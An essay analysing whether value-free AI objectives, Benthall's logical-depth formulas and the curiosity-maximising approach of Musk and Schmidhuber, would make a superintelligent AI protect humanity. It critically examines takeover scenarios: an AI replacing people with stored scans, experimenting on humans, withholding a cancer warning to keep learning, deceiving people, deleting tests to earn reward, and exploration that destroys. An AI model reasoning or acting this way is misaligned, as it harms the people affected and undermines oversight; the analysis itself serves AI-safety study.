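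But depth poorly reflects the value of copies. Bennett says that adding a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient greatly increases the flask's organised complexity, which then changes little while the bacterium multiplies into billions. Similarly, printing a second copy of a book adds almost no depth, even though Vidal and Delahaye begin from our wish to multiply and share books. A single DNA molecule contains evidence of billions of years of evolution, so an AI told to preserve depth might keep a frozen sample of each species and lose little depth by letting the animals die. People differ from each other more than bacteria do, but they share most of their biology and much of their culture, so the depth lost when someone dies would greatly understate how much most of us think the death matters. Vidal and Delahaye list how to handle copies and erasures among the issues their framework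 has to address.

Logical depth is also found in things that hardly anyone wants, such as the smallpox virus and the malaria parasite, which have long evolutionary histories. A hard drive full of answers to difficult logic puzzles could be deeper than any novel, and an AI told to "augment organised complexity" would then have reason to make more such drives. Something people do want, such as relief from a headache, needn't add any depth.

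The examples that support the theory also come from human taste. We may value books and living things because they took a long time to produce, or we may value them for other reasons. An alien that cared only about symmetry could fully understand logical depth and still prefer crystals.

### Benthall's formula

An AI that maximised depth alone would have no particular need for people, because computers can carry out long computations without them. Sebastian Benthall tried to solve this problem in 2014 in two posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He imagined a "supercontroller", a machine arbitrarily good at maximising whatever function its designers give it. He wanted a function that would keep humanity in existence, even if it didn't create a utopia.

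The first post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, uses relative depth. Let $D(u)$ be the depth of the universe at some future time, and let $D(u/h)$ be the computing time still needed if one already has $h$, a description of humanity. Benthall proposed that the machine should maximise

$$f(u)=\frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}.$$

Benthall meant this ratio to favour futures that build on human history, but it does the reverse. Suppose two futures each have a depth of 1,000 units. In one, human civilisation continues, and knowing $h$ reduces the remaining work to 400 units, so the ratio is 0.4. In the other, machines have replaced everything human, so knowing $h$ saves nothing and the ratio is 1, the highest possible. During the discussion, Benthall agreed that something was seriously wrong with his formulas and suggested almost the opposite.

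The second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, adopts the new version:

$$g(u)=D(u)-D(u/h).$$

Now the future that continues civilisation scores 1,000 − 400 = 600, and the one without people scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The second term protects people, because computation that does not use $h$ adds equally to both terms and cancels out. Benthall suggests that $h$ could include human DNA, the structure of our brains, our culture and technology, and perhaps the entire record of history.

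This protection is weaker than it looks. Benthall's informal reasoning treats depths as if they added up, so that knowing $h$ can never save more than the work of producing $h$. If $D(h)$ is 600 units, no future can then score much more than 600. These four futures would tie:

| Future | $D(u)$ | $D(u/h)$ | $g(u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation continues for a while | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Civilisation continues for much longer | 5,000 | 4,400 | 600 |
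| Only a stored copy of $h$ remains | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| A machine scrambles $h$ over and over | 10,600 | 10,000 | 600 |

Depths don't add up exactly, as Benthall says, so the real scores would differ somewhat, but the formula gives living people no clear advantage over a record of them. A commenter on the first post had asked why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, store the scans on a hard drive and wipe out the living. Benthall compared storing humanity until some later time to freezing sick people until a cure exists, and thought it would still count as maintaining human existence, though many of the people stored would presumably disagree.

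### What the machine might do instead

The last row of the table comes from a reply to the second post. The commenter predicted that the machine would repeatedly apply a hash function to $h$ and fill the universe with the result. A hash function scrambles data into a string that looks random, and repeating it many times is a standard way to make passwords slower to guess. The computation would be long and would depend on human data, but it wouldn't use anything interesting about humans.

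Benthall was not convinced, because he thought the argument depended on whether the scrambled data were truly random, and truly random data would be shallow. Another reply pointed out that filling the universe with copies of one result would limit its depth. But a further comment suggested that the machine could keep scrambling instead of copying.

Other commenters described futures that did contain people. In one, the machine enslaves humanity as the moving parts of a giant computer. Benthall replied that the computer's depth would owe little to its parts being human. He contrasted it with a world where everyone makes art about the human condition, which draws on humanity itself, but while describing that world he began to doubt his mathematics. The commenter saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth. In another future, people lie drugged in pods while screens feed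 them selected information, because free people would be inefficient. Benthall answered that human choices are some of the most complex computations people perform, so a machine designed to maximise depth should favour freedom. He admitted that he hadn't yet argued for this.

A third commenter asked whether the function could rank a future in which you don't stub your toe above one in which you do. Benthall replied that people stub their toes all the time and humanity survives. That is a fair defence of a function meant only to prevent extinction. But the commenter also imagined that people might produce the most depth when pain made them think frantically, and nothing in the function would stop a machine from torturing them for that purpose.

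### Putting humanity into the formula

Another objection is that the proposal depends almost entirely on $h$. If designers can describe humanity well enough to put it into the formula, they could tell the machine not to let humanity disappear. Benthall answers that nobody knows how to specify what is essential about humanity, and that it is easier to record everything that might be relevant. The record would include human values, even if nobody could locate them in it.

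They would be there along with everything else. A full record of history includes slavery as well as its abolition, and a future that continued an old war could draw on that record as much as one that ended it. The formula doesn't distinguish the parts we would like to continue from the rest. Benthall proposed a variant, $g^*$, that averages over many possible computations instead of only the quickest. He thought this would favour futures that continue any ethical process already under way in $h$, though "only marginally". But the averaging would also favour futures that continue the war.

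Someone also has to decide what goes into the record. A literate empire leaves far more material than a people who passed on their history by word of mouth, so a designer who used existing archives would represent the empire in much more detail. The formula gives weight to other species only where they appear in the human record. Benthall warned that his first function might lead to "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life". Vidal and Delahaye wanted an ethic that extraterrestrials could adopt, but extraterrestrials would have little reason to adopt one that treats their own history as wasted computation. The objective favours humans by design because the formula includes $h$, and removing $h$ would leave them with no special protection.

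The choice of computer used to measure depth could also matter. One commenter argued that physics and human brains are both slow ways to compute, so the shortest route to a given future would probably bypass them. Benthall suggested measuring depth on an imaginary computer that simulates physics, which he thought would rule out such shortcuts. He would accept more efficient hardware replacing our brains, as long as it preserved whatever the designers had thought important enough to include.

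No one appears to have trained an agent to maximise either effective complexity or logical depth. No program can calculate either quantity exactly for every object. According to Bennett, one can prove with exponential effort that a deep object is deep, but not that a shallow object is shallow. Benthall deliberately chose an incomputable function, hoping to settle the goal first and look for safe approximations later. A commenter urged him to lower his confidence until he had a toy model in which he could prove that the function preserves human values, or at least the existence of an agent. Benthall agreed that he needed such a model, but neither post contains one.

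## Would a curious AI protect people?

Benthall tried to protect humanity by writing a record of it into the AI's objective. Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that a designer needn't mention people, because a curious enough AI would find them interesting and keep them. Schmidhuber has also predicted that advanced AIs will take an interest in us. If they are right, curiosity is a value-free goal that is safe to maximise, at least in the sense that people would survive.

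### What Musk and Schmidhuber have said

Musk described the idea on Fox News in April 2023, when he announced plans for an AI that would seek "maximum truth". The Decoder (2023) reports that he compared people to chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but don't. That July he launched xAI and said, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting. He preferred curiosity to programmed morality because with morality "you have to ask whose morality".

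Musk gave a fuller version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argued that an AI with this mission would have to be curious, stay in existence and spread intelligence. He argued that it would also want to see where humanity was heading. He said these outcomes were probable, not certain, and he didn't expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are.

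In October 2026 Musk repeated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson. In TMTPost's Chinese translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*, he says that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see what it becomes. He later says that an AI a million times smarter than people would probably not care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in their habitat. Only the first prediction gives the AI a reason to help anyone. Chimpanzees are endangered, and as Patel objected in February, people who want to understand the universe aren't expanding the chimpanzees' range.

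Schmidhuber's predictions differ from one another in a similar way. His 2017 interview in The Hindu is headlined "AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us". According to an episode description on VoiceRank, he expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and motivated to protect life. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says that they will lose interest in life once they understand it, and will then learn most from others of their own kind.

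In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he bases his reassurance on indifference instead. He says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. They won't kill us just for being less intelligent, any more than we kill ants for that, and he adds that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the people. But builders don't check for ants' nests before pouring concrete for a car park. Ants survive because we have no use for some of the places they live, whereas a superintelligence might have a use for everywhere we live.

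### A mission and a training objective

A company's models learn from their training objective rather than from the company's stated mission. Patel pointed out to Musk that most of the computing in training goes into problems with checkable answers, and that a model can earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by deleting the test. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Neither of them described a reward for curiosity. Rewarding a model for designing rockets that work should teach it a lot of physics, but doesn't ensure that it will want to understand people.

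An AI does not need curiosity to do science, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chess programs beat people without feeling any drive to win, and an AI could likewise test hypotheses without fascination. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth for its own sake from valuing it because accurate predictions serve some other goal. An AI that valued truth only for the second reason would study people only as far as the results helped it with that goal.

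Even if xAI did reward curious behaviour, the AI might not learn the kind of curiosity xAI wanted. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test in training by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children would complicate the picture.

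A designer could avoid some of this guesswork by using an explicit formula for curiosity. But agents that maximise such formulas may prefer watching a television showing random static, or encrypted data followed by its key, to watching anything people do.

Musk also relies on truth-seeking. He says that forcing an AI to lie or accept contradictions could drive it insane, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts to reconcile two conflicting orders. Patel replied that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also made real discoveries. Musk thought they had to seek the truth to make things work, and many were trapped in systems they didn't believe in. That may be so, but their knowledge of how rockets work didn't determine what their governments used rockets for.

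### What else could the AI do with the Earth?

For a curious AI to protect people, four things have to be true:

- People are informative.
- They teach the AI more than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
- They go on doing so for as long as they want to live.
- The AI learns most about them by leaving them alive and free.

Musk's comparison with moons and asteroids supports only the claim that people are informative. An AI that could rearrange the Earth would have more options than people and bare rock. When Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that "we're more interesting than rocks". Patel suggested that the AI might find robots more interesting, and Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little. Patel then pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect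 that, for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study wouldn't be human.

Musk's better argument is that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots or solar cells, and would destroy all the information about how humanity might develop. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI with the rest of the solar system would lose very little by leaving the Earth to us.

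Learning from people would satisfy an AI that wanted to learn a great deal, but not one that wanted to learn as much as possible. Suppose people would teach the AI 100 units of knowledge, and an observatory built from the same materials would teach it 101. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would build the observatory, even if it already had a trillion units from elsewhere. People are safe only if they would teach the AI more than the alternative every time it makes this comparison.

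### When there is nothing left to learn

The AI would also have to keep learning more from people than from the alternatives. Suppose it learns 100 units from people in the first year and the amount halves every ten years, while it would learn a steady 10 units a year from the observatory. After about 33 years, it would learn more from the observatory. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats, learned what happened, and went back to experiments such as testing how long rats would struggle before they drowned.

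People keep changing, and new music, discoveries and political movements might keep the yearly amount above 10 for a very long time. But an AI with no other goal would then have a reason to keep people surprising, and it might learn more from a war than from a peaceful century.

Theoretical work on agents that want only knowledge makes this problem more precise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two such agents, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced between 2011 and 2013. Both start with a list of possible theories of the world and give each theory $\nu$ a probability $w(\nu)$. The entropy-seeking agent wants experiences that it considered unlikely. If it gave an experience $e$ the probability $\xi(e)$, averaged over its theories, it values that experience at $-\log_2 \xi(e)$ bits. The information-seeking agent wants experiences that change its mind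 about the theories, and its gain is

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)},$$

where $w(\nu\mid e)$ is the probability of the theory after the experience.

Suppose each agent considers two theories about a woman's lunch equally likely: she always has soup, or she tosses a coin to choose between soup and salad. One day she has salad. The agents had given this a probability of 1/4, so the entropy-seeking agent gets 2 bits of reward. The information-seeking agent, which is now certain about the coin, gets 1 bit. From then on, every lunch earns the entropy-seeking agent 1 bit and the information-seeking agent nothing, because it already knows which theory is true.

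Unpredictability alone gives neither agent a reason to prefer a person to a coin. Her choices never stop rewarding the entropy-seeker, but that doesn't make it a safer companion, because it would get the same bit from tossing the coin itself. Noise can distract it just as the television distracted the other agents. If the agents consider only theories without randomness, the two measures agree. Her choices then always have a hidden cause to discover, but so does each toss of the coin.

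An information-seeking agent can also run out of things to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that if the agent's initial uncertainty about the theories has finite entropy, it can gain only a finite amount of information. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely theories can expect to gain at most 10 bits ever. A realistic list of theories would be vastly longer, so the agent's curiosity might last for millions of years, but the mathematics doesn't imply that it would spend any of that time on people.

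One attractive property of knowledge-seeking agents is that they have little reason to deceive themselves. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents that could replace their own observations with anything they liked. An agent that wants a high reward signal can show itself one, but an agent that wants knowledge learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up, so it has a reason to keep looking at the real ones. This supports Musk's hope that a truth-seeking AI wouldn't deceive itself. The AI might still deceive us, since, as Patel argued, an AI can lie to people and still be right about physics.

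### Studying people and serving them

Suppose an AI thinks there is an even chance that a chemical in a town's water causes cancer. If it warns the residents, they stop drinking the water and it learns nothing from them about the chemical. If it keeps quiet and counts the cancer cases, it can gain up to 1 bit of information about whether the chemical causes cancer. An AI that only wanted to learn from the residents would therefore keep quiet, even though a warning would serve them better.

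Curiosity gives an AI some reason to leave people free. An AI that wants to know what humanity would become on its own won't find out if it interferes too much. But curing a disease is also interference. A wildlife film-maker who wants to record natural behaviour may let a lion kill a zebra, and an AI that watched us for the same reason might let an epidemic run its course.

Experiments usually teach more than observation does. Alexander suggests that a maximally curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. He thinks it would most likely scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simulations until it lost interest in them. The simulations could be crude if that were enough to answer its questions.

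Yudkowsky and Soares expect a horrible outcome even if people turned out to be the most fascinating thing possible. They also consider an AI that valued us as historical relics, which might preserve our brains or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. Like the stored copy of humanity that satisfied Benthall's formula, this would save the information but not the people. They don't rule out a good outcome, but they think it would require the AI to value everything people need to flourish, in just the right way.

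These scenarios are speculative, and nobody can calculate which experiment would teach a superintelligence the most. But the argument that curiosity would lead an AI to protect people works only if the AI would learn the most by treating them in a way they would accept, and neither Musk nor Schmidhuber has given a reason to expect that.

### Agents that try everything

Exploration can also destroy things by accident. Most theory in reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked what happens to an agent that is "strongly asymptotically optimal". Such an agent eventually acts as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, in any world that a computer could simulate.

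"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" assumes that nothing the agent can do in the real world brings nearly the maximum reward forever. It then proves that, for any event, the agent will either cause it or reach a point where it no longer has any real chance to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". The second term fits because an agent that can't destroy itself has lost the ability to do a great deal, like a person who can't even get hold of a pen.

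The proof starts with an agent that has tried some action 50 times and given up. In one possible world, everything so far looks the same, but the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that has to do well in every possible world can't ignore this one, so it tries again, and the same reasoning applies to the 52nd attempt. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 1% risk per attempt, that chance is at most about 0.7% after 500 attempts.

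The event could equally be the death of the last human, if the agent's observations would reveal it. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent would kill everyone, since it might first destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. But the guarantee of good performance doesn't protect people, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets the standard by doing the best it can there.

This result concerns agents that explore to collect reward, not agents whose only goal is knowledge. But two of the three best-known agents of the first type, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts in which they maximise expected information gain, as Orseau's agent does, and Cohen and colleagues show that this exploration gets them destroyed or incapacitated. An agent whose only goal was knowledge would have a reason to survive, since it can't learn after it is destroyed, but that reason doesn't extend to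 protecting the people around it.

The theorem doesn't apply if a designer gives up the guarantee. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable worlds by their probability, can also decide not to explore. In a simplified example, an agent can always take half a point, or try a second action that may start to give a full point at some unknown time. At the start, one try raises its expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a try at step 100 fails, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a full point, and it stops exploring because another try would lower its expected score to 0.46 or less.

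Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and less often as its knowledge grows. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. It takes only the exploratory risks that the mentor would take, so its safety depends on the mentor's judgement about which risks are worth taking.

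### Curiosity alongside other values

Curiosity probably protects people better than many other simple goals do. A paperclip maximiser has no reason to study something before turning it into paperclips. A curious AI that destroys something it doesn't yet understand loses the chance to learn more from it, and it can't bring back an extinct species. Suppose it could gain 50 units of knowledge by replacing us, but thinks there is a 10% chance that we would still teach it something worth 1,000. It should keep us, because the expected gain from doing so is 100 units. Once further study has cut that chance to 4%, the expected gain is only 40, and it should replace us. Curiosity may therefore give people more time, which could be valuable if they can use it to change the AI's goal.

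We may also want an AI to be curious in addition to having other values. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom. Such a mind might fill the universe with repetitions of one perfect experience. A taste for novelty would prevent that. But Yudkowsky's larger point was that a future shaped by only some of our values could be worthless, and an AI with only curiosity would lack almost all of them.

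Alexander likewise calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for making the AI safe. An AI that also cared about consent could study people by asking for volunteers. It would probably learn less than one that experimented on anyone it liked, so its designers would have to decide how much knowledge it should give up to respect a person's refusal.

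Musk doesn't rely entirely on curiosity. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best people could hope for, Musk said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to "expand human consciousness". That might protect people even if they were boring, but it is the kind of moral instruction that curiosity was supposed to replace.

Alexander adds that choosing curiosity doesn't let Musk avoid the question of whose morality to use, because he would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone. If he built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but an AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.
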